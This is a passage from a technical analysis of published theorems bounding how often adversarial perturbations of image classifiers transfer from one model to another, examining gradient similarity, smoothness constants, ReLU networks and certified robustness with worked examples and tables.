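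Guaranteeing that every successful perturbation transfers requires a strong condition. The constant c_F comes from the image with the weakest guaranteed component against F's gradient, while c_G comes from the image on which G is hardest to fool, which can be a different image. A perturbation that barely fools F on one image can therefore remove the guarantee for all the others, even if each perturbation transfers easily on its own image.

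### Two identical models

The theorem also fails in the simplest case, where F and G are the same model. Every successful attack then transfers, and the transfer probability is at least 1 − α − η_F, or 0.90 with the 5% rates above. The gradients are identical, so S_low = 1 and t = c_F.

With the printed constants, the quantities inside c_F and c_G now differ only in the sign of the curvature allowance, which makes F's value larger than G's by βε²/‖∇ℓ_F(x, y_t)‖ at each input. Since c_F is the maximum of F's values and c_G is the minimum of G's, c_F ≥ c_G. The theorem's lower bound is then at most −0.15, although the true probability is at least 0.90.

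Leaving y_t out of c_G helps only if the attack succeeds on every image that the model classifies correctly. On any image where the attack fails, another label already has the lowest loss, so leaving out y_t changes nothing, and c_F ≥ c_G again. The untargeted theorem is vacuous for identical models even if the attack never fails.

The two-class image from the previous section (clean loss 0.35, gradient length 2, ε = 0.5, β = 0.8) shows where the theorem loses information. Suppose an untargeted perturbation only just fools the model, so that both labels have a loss of ln 2. This implies only that its component along the gradient is at least 0.243ε, because curvature may have raised the loss. To guarantee that the same perturbation fools the same model again, the theorem requires a component of 0.443ε, because curvature might lower the loss. The proof treats the curvature as favourable on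 F and unfavourable on G, although here F and G are the same model and have the same curvature.

The same problem arises with two nearly identical models, because the theorem compares them only through their gradients at the clean image and a shared bound on curvature. It does not use any similarity in their predictions or in how their gradients change along the perturbation.

### How much similarity does a guarantee need?

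The theorem can be informative only if t < c_G, or equivalently

ε√(2 − 2S_low) < c_G − c_F.

A successful perturbation cannot have a component below −ε, so c_F is at least −ε. The constant c_G is normally zero or negative, because a positive value would mean that G outputs the target label on every image, even after a perturbation that slightly raises its loss for that label to first order. With c_G ≤ 0, the right-hand side is at most ε, so √(2 − 2S_low) must be below 1, which means S_low must be above 1/2. Reversing the signs gives the same requirement for untargeted attacks. This is only a minimum, and in the example above the direct argument needs an S_low of 0.755.

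The threshold of 1/2 comes from the lemma, not from the geometry of the gradients. At that cosine, the lemma's lower bound on a full gradient step's component along the other gradient is zero. The lemma also subtracts too much when the gradients differ only slightly. If cos θ = 0.99, the gradients are about 8° apart. A full gradient step's component is only 1% smaller along the other gradient, but the lemma subtracts 14% of ε. For small angles, the amount the lemma subtracts grows in proportion to the angle, while the actual reduction for a gradient step grows with the square of the angle.

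In the example, using the exact rotation formula instead of the lemma lowers the required cosine similarity from 0.755 to 0.607. If a perturbation has a component of 0.9ε against F's gradient, it makes an angle of at most 25.8° with the direction opposite to that gradient. A component of 0.2ε against G's gradient corresponds to an angle of 78.5°. The guarantee therefore holds if the two gradients are at most 52.6° apart, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.607.

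The source model's constant can also be improved. Anyone with access to F can measure how far the perturbation follows F's gradient, δ · u, instead of inferring it from F's prediction as in the theorem. For a single gradient step, δ · u is ε in an untargeted attack and −ε in a targeted one, regardless of F's loss or curvature. In the two-class example, using this value guarantees that a full gradient step fools G at any cosine above 0.443, whereas the lemma requires at least 0.845.

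An attacker still cannot calculate the guarantee in advance, because computing S_low requires G's gradients. The constant c_G also includes G's losses on the perturbed images, and anyone who knows these losses already knows whether the attack fooled G.

For targeted attacks, the fixed threshold of ln 2 can replace the lowest loss of the other labels in c_G, which avoids this second problem. The bound then requires only G's clean losses and gradients and a limit on β. Someone who can inspect both models can therefore assess an attack without running it on G, but an attacker who cannot inspect G still has no guarantee.

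### What remains of the published interpretation?

*TRS* argues that β is small relative to ε and that the target's gradients are relatively large, so c_G should be small. It then writes the bound as C − k√(1 − S_low), where C and k are positive, and concludes that higher gradient similarity raises the lower bound. Zhang and colleagues interpret the bound the same way, but use a local measure of curvature in place of β.

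The formula increases with S_low if the other quantities stay fixed. But a small β does not guarantee a small c_G or a positive C, because it shrinks only the curvature allowance, and c_G also includes a difference between losses. In the two-class example, at the point where G is just fooled, that difference contributes 0.343ε to G's requirement, while the curvature allowance contributes only 0.1ε.

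The same argument would also make c_F small. If both constants were zero, C would be −2α − η_F − η_G, which is −0.20 when α, η_F and η_G are all 5%, and the bound could not be positive at any gradient similarity. A positive C requires c_F to be well below c_G, which means the attack must push much harder against F's gradient than it would need to in order to fool G.

*TRS* also argues that a larger β reduces C, increases k and weakens the bound. This is correct if the losses and gradients stay fixed. The next table varies β in the previous table's example, with ε = 0.5 and gradients of length 2 on the images that determine the constants. At β = 0.8, the curvature allowance in each constant is 0.1ε.

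| β | C | k | S_low above which the theorem is positive | S_low needed by the direct argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 1.49 | 0.755 | 0.595 |
| 0.8 | 0.61 | 1.68 | 0.870 | 0.755 |
| 1.6 | 0.44 | 1.92 | 0.948 | 0.875 |

Smoother models need less gradient similarity for a guarantee, under both the direct argument and the theorem. Smoothness raises the lower bound but makes it less sensitive to similarity. As β falls, k falls too, so a given change in √(1 − S_low) changes the bound by less. The formula therefore does not support the paper's conclusion that smoothness strengthens the correlation between gradient similarity and the lower bound.

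The sound part of the result, for an attacker with some knowledge of both models, is the condition t ≤ c_G, or its sharper version with the exact rotation. Every perturbation that fools F also fools G if the gradients align closely enough and the losses curve little enough.

The lower bound does not assure a defender that attacks will fail to transfer. *TRS* uses it to motivate training models with less similar gradients and smoother losses. Reducing S_low can remove the guarantee that an attack transfers, but the attack may still transfer just as often. Reducing β alone strengthens the guarantee, which helps the attacker. Evidence that these changes protect a model must come from an upper bound or from experiments.

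## When is transfer guaranteed to be rare?

*TRS* proves an upper bound on the transfer probability for targeted attacks and another of almost the same form for untargeted ones. Unlike the lower bound, both require the gradient bound B.

### The theorem and its constants

Suppose both models are β-smooth and neither has an input gradient longer than B. Then, for any perturbation of length at most ε,

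Pr(transfer) ≤ (ξ_F + ξ_G) / [ℓ_min − εB(1 + κ) − βε²], where κ = √((1 + S_high)/2),

provided that the denominator is positive.

The numerator adds ξ_F and ξ_G, the two models' mean losses for the true label on clean images. (The paper calls them empirical risks, although they are averages over the whole data distribution, not over a sample.) The constant ℓ_min is the smallest loss that either model gives to a wrong label on any clean image. With cross-entropy, ℓ_min = 4 means no wrong label gets a probability above e⁻⁴, or 1.8%. For a targeted attack, ℓ_min takes into account only the target label y_t.

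The theorem assumes that the attack is effective against F, but the failure rate α does not appear in the bound. Yang and colleagues explain that an upper bound needs to consider only completely successful attacks. But the proof never uses the attack's success rate, or even the fact that the attacker computed δ on F. The bound therefore holds for every perturbation of length up to ε, including one computed with access to both models.

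### The proof

Suppose an untargeted perturbation δ transfers at an image x with true label y. Then on x + δ, F outputs a wrong label a and G outputs a wrong label b, which may differ from a. On each model, the loss for the true label has therefore become at least as large as the loss for the wrong label that the model outputs. The proof limits how far these two losses can move towards each other.

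The wrong label's loss starts at ℓ_min or higher. Its gradient has length at most B, so the loss falls by at most εB plus the curvature allowance:

ℓ_F(x + δ, a) ≥ ℓ_min − εB − βε²/2.

The same holds for G and b.

The true label's loss rises by at most δ · g_F + βε²/2 on F and δ · g_G + βε²/2 on G. If the gradients g_F and g_G are an angle θ apart, δ makes an angle of at least θ/2 with at least one of them. By the earlier limit on shared perturbations, the component of δ along that gradient is at most ε√((1 + cos θ)/2), and so at most εκ. The true label's loss therefore rises by no more than εκB + βε²/2 on at least one of the two models.

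On that model, the two losses can meet only if the true label's loss was already high on the clean image:

ℓ(x, y) ≥ ℓ_min − εB(1 + κ) − βε² = D.

For example, take ℓ_min = 4, B = 2, ε = 1, perpendicular gradients and negligible curvature. The wrong label's loss can fall from 4 to no lower than 2, so the true label's loss must reach at least 2 for the attack to transfer. On the less aligned model, the true label's loss can rise by at most 1.414. It must therefore have started at 0.586 or higher, which corresponds to a score of 0.56 or lower for the true label.

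By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction ξ_F/D of images have a clean loss of at least D on F, and at most a fraction ξ_G/D have a loss that high on G. The theorem's bound is the sum of these two fractions, because the less aligned model may be F on some images and G on others.

The curvature term can be halved, although this change is not in the paper. B limits the gradient everywhere, so the wrong label's loss can never fall by more than εB and needs no curvature allowance.

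Second, the definition of ℓ_min covers too many images. In the targeted theorem, the minimum runs over all inputs, including pictures of the target class. A good model gives these a loss close to zero for y_t, which makes the denominator negative. The untargeted theorem uses only images from the data, but one confidently misclassified image has the same effect. The restriction that corrected c_F and c_G also solves this problem. It limits the minimum to images that both models classify correctly and, for targeted attacks, excludes images of the target class. The proof still works because it uses ℓ_min only for images on which δ transfers. S_high can likewise be restricted to the true labels of those images.

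With this correction, ℓ_min always exceeds ln 2 = 0.693 under cross-entropy, because any label other than the highest-scoring one has a score below one half. The next section covers how much larger it is on real data. The calculations below use the corrected ℓ_min but keep the published term βε².

### How much does gradient similarity matter?

Similarity affects the bound only through the factor 1 + κ, which multiplies εB.

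| S_high | κ | Factor on εB | Reduction compared with identical gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.866 | 1.866 | 6.7% |
| 0.25 | 0.791 | 1.791 | 10.5% |
| 0 | 0.707 | 1.707 | 14.6% |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 25% |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 50% |

Making identical gradients perpendicular everywhere lowers the factor by less than 15%. Shortening the gradients by 15% lowers it slightly more, even if they remain identical. The factor falls further when the gradients oppose each other, but *TRS* does not train for this, on the grounds that two models with opposed gradients would contradict each other.

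Measured similarities suggest an even smaller effect. Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, compared the gradients of one source model with those of targets trained at different learning rates, using the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. The median cosine was about 0.25 at the higher learning rates and approached 0 as the learning rate fell. If these medians were the suprema, the factor would drop by less than 5%, from 1.79 to 1.71. The true suprema are at least as high as the medians, and κ changes more slowly at higher cosines.

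The effect is small because similarity limits only the rise in the true label's loss, while the fall in the wrong label's loss still contributes a full εB. In an untargeted attack, the two models may also output different wrong labels, and S does not compare gradients for different labels.

In a targeted attack, both models must output y_t, so the same lemma limits how well δ can align with their two gradients for y_t. This alone does not improve the bound, because the model whose gradient for y_t aligns less with δ may not be the one whose gradient for the true label aligns less. Each model could still contribute a full εB through one of its two labels.

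If the cosine compares the two models' gradients of the gap ℓ(x, y) − ℓ(x, y_t), which have length at most 2B, the lemma covers both losses at once and the factor becomes 2κ. For perpendicular gap gradients, the factor is 1.414, a reduction of 29%. With two classes and cross-entropy, the gap's gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of the true label's loss, so the original S_high is enough.

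### A ceiling that ignores similarity

The attack's success rate on G alone, among images that both models classify correctly, is also a ceiling on the transfer probability. The proof above gives a limit on this rate if it is applied to one model. The true label's loss can rise by at most εB and the wrong label's loss can fall by at most εB, so G's clean loss must be at least ℓ_min − 2εB. If this is positive, Markov's inequality gives

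Pr(transfer) ≤ ξ_G / (ℓ_min − 2εB).

The same bound holds with ξ_F in place of ξ_G, so a defender can use whichever is smaller. This calculation is not in *TRS* and does not require S_high or β.

Compared with this bound, the theorem has a smaller factor on εB but two mean losses in the numerator. To compare them on equal terms, subtract βε² from both denominators. If the mean losses are equal and the gradients perpendicular, the theorem gives the lower ceiling only when

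1.707εB < ℓ_min − βε² < 2.293εB.

The theorem's denominator is negative below this range, and the single-model bound is lower than the theorem's above it. With S_high = 0.9, the range shrinks to between 1.975εB and 2.025εB. Unequal mean losses also narrow the range. If one mean loss is five times the other, the upper end for perpendicular gradients drops from 2.293εB to 2.059εB.

The single-model bound does not need the βε² term. Without that term, the theorem improves on the single-model bound only when ℓ_min lies between 1.707εB + βε² and 2.293εB − βε². This range is empty when βε ≥ 0.293B.

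Zimmer and Karame split the theorem's bound into one term for each model, with separate values of B and β. The split is valid because the proof treats the models separately before adding their contributions, and it tightens the bound when one model has shorter gradients than the other. In an example with ℓ_min = 4, ε = 1, mean losses of 0.05, perpendicular gradients and negligible curvature, B is 2 for F and 1 for G. The split then lowers the bound from 0.17 to 0.11. The single-model bound for G is lower still, at 0.025, because it leaves out F.

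They then replace β with the largest curvature found at the data points. The proof doesn't justify this step, because the curvature between x and x + δ can be greater than at x, so the new ceiling may be too low. They also conclude that a less smooth target lowers the ceiling, but under the formula this is true only if gradient similarity falls enough to outweigh the extra curvature.

Guarantees for single models came well before the transfer theorems. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) considers a network whose whole output vector has a Lipschitz constant L. The margin is the gap between the largest and second-largest outputs, and no perturbation shorter than the margin divided by √2·L can change the prediction. According to *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022), this radius cannot be improved if only L is known about the network.

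Such a radius also limits transfer. If G classifies 950 of 1,000 images correctly and 900 of those have a certified radius above ε, at most 50 images can count as transfers from any source model. This method uses each image's own margin, so it needs neither ℓ_min nor Markov's inequality, but it does require a small, known L. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that multiplying the constants of an ordinary network's layers usually greatly overestimates L, which makes the radii very small. It also describes networks designed to keep L small, for which certifying an image takes one run.

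### A worked example

The table compares the ceilings for ℓ_min = 4, B = 2, mean losses of 0.05 and perpendicular gradients. A dash means the denominator is zero or negative.

| ε | Theorem, β = 0 | Theorem, β = 0.2 | Theorem, β = 0.5 | Single-model bound, any β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.044 | 0.045 | 0.046 | 0.025 |
| 0.8 | 0.079 | 0.088 | 0.105 | 0.063 |
| 0.9 | 0.108 | 0.131 | 0.191 | 0.125 |
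| 1.0 | 0.17 | 0.26 | Vacuous | – |
| 1.1 | 0.41 | Vacuous | – | – |
| 1.2 | – | – | – | – |

At ε = 1, the theorem gives a ceiling where the single-model bound gives none, but a small amount of curvature removes that ceiling. With β = 0.5, the denominator is 0.086, less than the numerator of 0.1. At ε = 0.5, the theorem's ceiling is almost twice the single-model bound.

With β = 0, the theorem becomes better than the single-model bound at ε = 0.87, where both give a ceiling of about 9.8%. Whenever the theorem's ceiling is lower than that in this example, the single-model bound's ceiling is lower still. With β = 0.5, the theorem is better only between ε = 0.976 and ε = 0.997, where its ceiling is above 50%.

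The upper bound of 0.17 may be far too high. Suppose the models have ten classes and use cross-entropy. Since ℓ_min = 4, the nine wrong labels together get at most 16.5% of the probability on any image that both models classify correctly, so the true label's loss is at most 0.18. Transfer is therefore impossible, because it requires a clean loss of at least 0.586 on one of the models. Markov's inequality gives a looser bound because it uses only the mean loss.

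### Why an effective attack leaves no room

The theorem applies only when the radius is small enough to keep its denominator positive, but an attack with too small a radius cannot fool F. In the example, the single-model bound implies that an attack needs ε of at least 0.987 to fool F on 95% of images. The theorem stops being informative at ε = 1.14 for β = 0, at 1.07 for β = 0.2 and at 0.997 for β = 0.5.

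Even this narrow range depends on the best case for the attacker, in which F's gradients have their maximum length B along the whole path. If they are typically half that length, the attacker needs an ε of about 2, where the theorem gives no upper bound.

For cross-entropy, the score-weighted gradients of all the labels' losses sum to zero, because the scores add up to 1. If no label's loss has a gradient longer than B, and the true label has score p, then the gradient of the true label's loss has length at most B(1 − p)/p. For a clean loss of 0.05, p is 0.951 and this limit is 0.051B, whereas the theorem's limit is B. On a confidently classified image, gradient similarity therefore affects only a very small first-order term, and a perturbation can raise the true label's loss substantially only through curvature.

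Let s be the share of images that both models classify correctly and on which the attack fools F. F's mean clean loss on these images is at most ξ_F/s, so at least one of them has a clean loss t no greater than ξ_F/s. Since p = e⁻ᵗ, the true label's loss on the perturbed version of that image is at most t + (eᵗ − 1)εB + βε²/2. To fool F, it must reach the loss of a wrong label, which is at least ℓ_min − εB. This requires

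ℓ_min ≤ t + eᵗεB + βε²/2.

Putting this limit into the theorem's denominator gives

D ≤ t − (1 + κ − eᵗ)εB − βε²/2.

If the gradients are perpendicular, the expression in brackets is positive whenever t is below 0.535. D is then less than t, and therefore less than ξ_F/s, so the theorem's upper bound, (ξ_F + ξ_G)/D, is greater than s(1 + ξ_G/ξ_F). If the mean losses are also equal, the bound is greater than 2s.

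The transfer probability can never exceed s, the rate at which the attack fools F, so measuring s already gives an upper bound less than half the theorem's. With mean losses of 0.05, the same is true for any attack that fools F on at least 9.4% of images. If the attack fools F on at least half of images, the theorem is vacuous or does not apply, whatever the values of ε, B, β and ℓ_min.

This result also limits the argument in *TRS* that smoother models strengthen the link between gradient similarity and transfer by narrowing the gap between the lower and upper bounds. With cross-entropy and equally small mean losses, the upper bound gives no information whenever the lower bound exceeds one half, because the attack must then fool F on more than half of the images.

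The conditional transfer rate can be 100% even when the ceiling is low. At ε = 0.5 in the example, no attack can fool F on more than 2.5% of the images that both models classify correctly, but every perturbation that fools F could also fool G.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues use the same Lipschitz property to argue that shorter gradients might increase the conditional rate. They prove that perturbing the images increases the difference between the two models' mean losses by at most 2εB, and they take similar losses as a sign that perturbations may transfer. But the losses are also similar when a perturbation fools neither model. A smaller B lowers the upper bound on transfer by making each model harder to fool, but this does not determine how often the remaining successful perturbations transfer.

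## Do real networks meet the assumptions?

Both theorems assume that the models have a finite smoothness constant β and that the perturbation is small in the Euclidean norm. They also describe each pair of models by its most extreme gradient similarity. The upper bound works only if ℓ_min, the smallest loss for a wrong label, is large.

### ReLU networks have no finite β

Most image networks use the activation function ReLU(z) = max(0, z). They include the ResNet-20 models that *TRS* trains on CIFAR-10 and the ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 models that Zhang and colleagues use as source models. The slope of ReLU is 0 for negative z and 1 for positive z, so the network's input gradient jumps when the input crosses a point where a unit switches on.

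Suppose the gradient jumps by 0.1 at a switching point. For two images 0.001 apart on either side of it, the change in the gradient is 100 times the distance between them. For two images a millionth apart, it is 100,000 times the distance. This ratio grows without limit as the images get closer, so β is infinite. The lower bound on transfer is then minus infinity, and the denominator of the upper bound is never positive.

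*TRS* says that β is small compared with the perturbation radius ε, but does not measure β. Even for a smooth network, this comparison depends on the units. Changing the pixel scale from 0–1 to 0–255 divides β/ε by about 16.6 million without changing the network or the attack. The curvature allowance βε²/2 does not depend on the pixel scale and can be compared directly with the losses.

The theorems don't need β. Let Δ be the largest difference between the gradient at x and the gradient at any point within ε of x. The error of the linear approximation is then at most Δε, which can replace βε²/2 in both proofs. A ReLU network has a finite Δ, because two gradients of length at most B differ by at most 2B. But if 2B is all that is known about Δ, the allowance is 2εB, twice the largest change in the loss that the perturbation could cause. An informative result needs a much smaller upper bound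 on Δ for each image, and checking a sample of points gives only a lower bound.

### From pixel limits to Euclidean lengths

The theorems limit the perturbation's Euclidean length, while the experiments limit the change to each pixel value. Zhang and colleagues write that the theorem extends to per-pixel limits. One valid extension uses the smallest Euclidean ball that contains every allowed perturbation. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so a limit of 8/255 per value allows a length of up to 8/255 × √3,072 ≈ 1.74.

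The table converts the limits from several experiments. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet, here with 224-by-224-pixel images. The last column gives the largest gradient bound B for which the upper bound's denominator is positive, assuming ℓ_min = 4, perpendicular gradients and no curvature.

| Experiment | Limit per value | Euclidean length | Curvature allowance βε²/2 | Largest B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
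| Zhang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 1.74 | 1.5β | 1.35 |
| *TRS*, CIFAR-10 | 0.04 | 2.2 | 2.5β | 1.06 |
| *TRS*, MNIST | 0.3 | 8.4 | 35β | 0.28 |
| Zhang and colleagues, ImageNette | 4/255 | 6.1 | 19β | 0.39 |
| Zhang and colleagues, ImageNette | 16/255 | 24.3 | 296β | 0.10 |

One-step sign attacks reach these lengths, except where clipping shortens the perturbation. Perturbations are also longer at higher resolution. At the same per-pixel limit, a perturbation of an ImageNette image is 7 times as long as one of a CIFAR-10 image, so its curvature allowance is 49 times as large.

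A per-pixel limit also raises the gradient similarity that the lower bound needs. Under a Euclidean limit, a perturbation can put its whole length along F's gradient, and the theorem then requires S_low to be above 1/2. Under a per-pixel limit, the perturbation with the largest component along F's gradient is the sign step, whose component is only a fraction r of its length. This fraction is the sum of the absolute gradient entries divided by √n times the gradient's length, where n is the number of values in the image. Since c_G − c_F can now be at most rε, the requirement becomes

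S_low > 1 − r²/2.

If the gradient entries follow a normal distribution, r is about 0.80 and the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.68. If only a tenth of the entries are nonzero and these are equal in magnitude, r is 0.32 and the threshold is 0.95. These values are not in *TRS*. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found that the gradient entries of robust classifiers cluster much more tightly around zero than those of ordinary ones, which may mean that the gradients are sparser and not just smaller overall. If so, the lower bound requires even closer alignment for robust models.

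### What can be guaranteed for smooth activations?

Networks with differentiable activations can have a finite β. Softplus, ln(1 + eᶻ), is a rounded version of ReLU whose second derivative never exceeds 1/4. The sharper function ln(1 + e^(kz))/k stays within 0.693/k of ReLU, but its second derivative reaches k/4. With k = 100, it differs from ReLU by at most 0.007, and its second derivative reaches 25. The guaranteed β therefore grows as the approximation gets closer to ReLU.

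Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, derive upper limits on the curvature of networks with differentiable activations and use them to certify predictions. A cruder calculation shows why such limits become loose with depth. Suppose that every layer multiplies its input by a matrix that stretches vectors by at most a factor s, and then applies softplus. After m layers, the network's outputs have a Lipschitz constant of at most L_m = sᵐ. Let K_m be a limit on how fast the matrix of the outputs' derivatives can change. Each new layer stretches the curvature of the layers before it and adds its own:

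K_m = s K_(m−1) + s² L_(m−1)²/4, starting from K_0 = 0 and L_0 = 1.

Feeding the outputs into a cross-entropy loss gives

β ≤ √2 K_m + L_m²/2.

The first term covers changes in the network's derivatives and the second covers changes in the scores.

| Layers | Guaranteed β, s = 1 | Guaranteed β, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 16 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 298 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 1.3 million |
| 20 | 7.6 | 1.3 trillion |

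With a perturbation limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and ℓ_min = 4, the upper bound requires β to be below 4/1.74² = 1.32, even if the gradients are so small that B contributes nothing. Only the two-layer network with s = 1 is guaranteed to satisfy this, but its guaranteed gradient bound of √2 = 1.41 exceeds the largest permissible B of 1.35.

The actual β may be far smaller than the calculated value, because the calculation assumes that the directions each layer stretches most line up through the whole network and that the activations are all at their most curved point at once. A guaranteed β is therefore too large to be useful for a deep network without tight control over its layers. Estimating β from samples instead may give a value too low for the transfer bound to hold.

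### Does curvature at the data points suffice?

Zhang and colleagues avoid the global constant by replacing β with σ̄, the maximum, over images in the data distribution, of the dominant eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian (its matrix of second derivatives). F and G each have their own σ̄, and S_low becomes the infimum over the data instead of over all inputs and labels. The rest of the proof follows the untargeted proof in *TRS*, except that it uses a linear bound on an indicator function instead of Markov's inequality. The resulting formula is the same.

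Since σ̄ is never larger than β, Zhang and colleagues present it as a tighter limit on how the gradient changes. But their appendix wrongly uses it to bound the error of the linear approximation. By Taylor's theorem, that error depends on the Hessian at some point between x and x + δ, but σ̄ limits the Hessian only at images from the data, and the points in between are generally not such images. They also cite the long-held view that adversarial examples lie off the manifold of clean data, and use it to explain why adversarial training makes gradients less similar.

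A one-pixel example shows how large the mistake can be. Let the difference between a network's outputs for the true and the wrong label, before conversion to scores, be

z(x) = 3 − x − 20 · ReLU(x − 0.1),

and suppose that every image in the data has x = 0. At that point the true label's score is 0.953, its loss is 0.049, the slope of the loss is 0.047 and its second derivative is 0.045. If σ̄ limited the curvature along the whole path, a perturbation of 0.5 could raise the loss to no more than 0.078. In fact it raises the loss to 5.5, because the ReLU unit switches on at x = 0.1.

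In a ReLU network, the Hessian at an image does not include these jumps. The outputs are linear between switching points, so all the measured curvature comes from converting those outputs into scores and a loss. With two classes, the dominant eigenvalue is p(1 − p)‖w‖², where p is the true label's score and w is the gradient of z. If w stays the same and p rises from 0.9 to 0.999, the eigenvalue falls by a factor of 90. A more confident network therefore appears smoother even when its outputs respond to the image in the same way.

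The choice of images can strengthen this effect, because networks tend to be most confident on images they were trained on. Zhang and colleagues propose estimating smoothness on a sample of the training set. Their standard CIFAR-10 source model classifies 100% of the training images correctly, compared with 94.4% of the test images. Their plots also show the average eigenvalue, while the theorem uses the largest.

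Taking the largest eigenvalue, in absolute value, over all points within ε of the data repairs the proof for differentiable networks. This constant lies between σ̄ and β. However, it would have to be bounded over a 3,072-dimensional ball around every image, so it loses the main practical advantage of σ̄, which can be estimated from clean images. For ReLU networks, even this constant fails, because jumps in the gradient do not appear in the second derivatives at any point.

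### How similar are real gradients?

Over all possible inputs, gradient similarity is likely to range from −1 to 1. This happens if F's loss has a local minimum inside the pixel range and curves upwards from it in every direction, and G's gradient there is not zero. Close to the minimum, F's gradient then takes every possible direction while G's hardly changes.

For example, let F's loss be (x₁² + x₂²)/2, which has its minimum at the origin, and let G's gradient be (1, 0) everywhere. The cosine between the two gradients is 1 at (0.01, 0) and −1 at (−0.01, 0). One such minimum, for any label, makes the lower bound vacuous and stops low similarity from tightening the upper bound.

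For S_low, Zhang and colleagues restrict the extremes to clean images and their true labels, which avoids minima that lie far from the data. But their explanation of adversarial training assumes that each training image is a local minimum of the loss, where the gradient is zero. Gradient similarity is undefined there, and computing the constants in their theorem would require dividing by zero. The assumption therefore cannot hold exactly in the theorem, though it may be a reasonable approximation for explaining adversarial training.

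Experiments usually report average similarity over a sample of images. S_low is never larger than the average or the median and may be much smaller, so neither can replace it. But if either is below 1/2, S_low is too, and the theorem's lower bound guarantees nothing at any error rate, attack strength or smoothness.

In the available measurements, the gradient similarity of ordinary networks is well below the 1/2 that the lower bound requires. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2017) found in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* that the gradients of different ImageNet networks were almost perpendicular. Zimmer and Karame measured medians of at most about 0.25 on clean CIFAR-10 images. The lower bound is therefore vacuous for those pairs, even if S_low covers only clean images.

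*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared four ordinary and four robust ImageNet classifiers using a coarser measure. It replaced each gradient entry with its sign, or with zero if its magnitude was below 0.00001, and averaged the cosine similarity between the resulting maps over 100 images. The average was near zero for pairs of ordinary classifiers and for mixed pairs, and was consistently positive only for pairs of robust classifiers.

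These are cosines between the signs of the gradients, not between the gradients themselves. If the entries of both gradients follow a joint normal distribution and few of them are set to zero, a gradient cosine of ρ gives a sign cosine of (2/π) arcsin ρ. A gradient cosine of 0.5 then corresponds to a sign cosine of 0.33, and one of 0.25 to 0.16. Values near zero therefore suggest that the ordinary classifiers are far below the threshold, unless their gradients agree at a few pixels where they are very large. The lower bound is more likely to apply to robust classifiers, although positive sign cosines alone do not show that their gradient cosines reach 1/2.

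These measurements are less informative about targeted attacks because they use the loss of the true label, whereas a targeted attack depends on the gradients for the target label. The theorem as printed takes S_low over all labels, so a low cosine for the true label still makes it vacuous. A version restricted to the target label would need separate measurements for that label.

### How large is ℓ_min in practice?

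As printed, ℓ_min is close to zero if the minimum is taken over a set that includes a picture of the target class or a confidently misclassified image. Zhang and colleagues' standard CIFAR-10 model has an accuracy of 94.4%, so it misclassifies about 560 of 10,000 test images. If it gives the wrong label a score of 0.9 on one of them, ℓ_min is at most 0.105.

Limiting ℓ_min to images that both models classify correctly removes these cases, but it still depends on the remaining image where a model is least certain. If a model assigns probability 0.51 to the right label and 0.49 to a wrong one on a single image, ℓ_min is at most 0.71, barely above 0.693, the lowest value it can take on correctly classified images. Among more than 9,000 such test images, at least one near tie like this is likely.

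With ℓ_min = 0.71, perpendicular gradients and a perturbation limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the denominator is positive only if B is below 0.24. A perturbation could then change each label's loss by at most 0.42, too little to fool the model on any image where the true label's score is above 0.70. Ordinary networks are much easier to fool. At the same limit, attacks computed on Zhang and colleagues' standard ResNet-18 fooled four other networks on 71% to 93% of images.

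There is a simple way to keep a few uncertain images from determining the whole bound. Choose a threshold ℓ*, and let q be the share of images on which either model gives some wrong label a loss below ℓ*. Even if all these images count as transfers, the bound becomes

Pr(transfer) ≤ q + (ξ_F + ξ_G)/[ℓ* − εB(1 + κ) − βε²].

This calculation is not in *TRS*. The earlier example, with B = 2, ε = 0.5, mean losses of 0.05, perpendicular gradients and no curvature, had an upper bound of 0.044 when ℓ_min = 4. If 5% of images fall below a threshold of 4, the bound rises to 0.094, which is still informative.

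A single successful attack on a confident prediction can force the threshold ℓ* to be high. Suppose an attack with a limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 fools a model on one image that it had classified correctly with a score of 0.99. Before the attack, the losses of the true label and the winning wrong label were at least 4.6 apart. The attack can change each loss by at most 1.74B, so B is at least 1.32. With perpendicular gradients, the denominator is then positive only if ℓ* exceeds 3.92. Every image on which either model gives some wrong label a score above 2% then counts toward q, so the upper bound is useful only if such images are rare.

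### Short gradients on confident predictions

The argument that c_G is small assumes that the target model has relatively long gradients. For untargeted attacks with cross-entropy loss, the gradients are short on confidently classified images. With a true-label score p of 0.99 and B = 3, the earlier limit of B(1 − p)/p on the gradient's length is about 0.03.

Suppose that a perturbation of length 1.74 fools G on such an image. The true label's loss must rise by at least 0.683, from 0.010 to 0.693 or more. The gradient accounts for at most 1.74 × 0.03 = 0.05 of that rise, so at least 0.63 comes from curvature. A valid curvature allowance must be at least that large, and dividing it by the gradient's length of 0.03 gives a c_G above 20. The theorem requires c_G to be below ε, which is 1.74 here.

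Because c_G is a maximum over the data, one image like this makes the untargeted lower bound vacuous. The direct argument without Markov's inequality also fails, because it would require perturbations of length 1.74 to have components above 20. Replacing β with σ̄ may hide the problem. The curvature at the clean image can be small, which makes c_G look acceptable, but the calculation then omits the curvature that allowed the attack to succeed.

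Targeted attacks avoid this weakness. On the same image, the gradient of a wrong label's loss can be close to B in length, so a first-order step can account for most of the change the attack needs. The targeted lower bound is therefore the more plausible of the two for confident networks, though it still requires a finite β and a high S_low.

No one seems to have published a value of either bound for a pair of trained networks. *TRS* reports the accuracy of its ensembles under attack and the success rates of transferred attacks. Zhang and colleagues compare success rates with average curvature and average similarity.

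## Do similarity and smoothness predict transfer in experiments?

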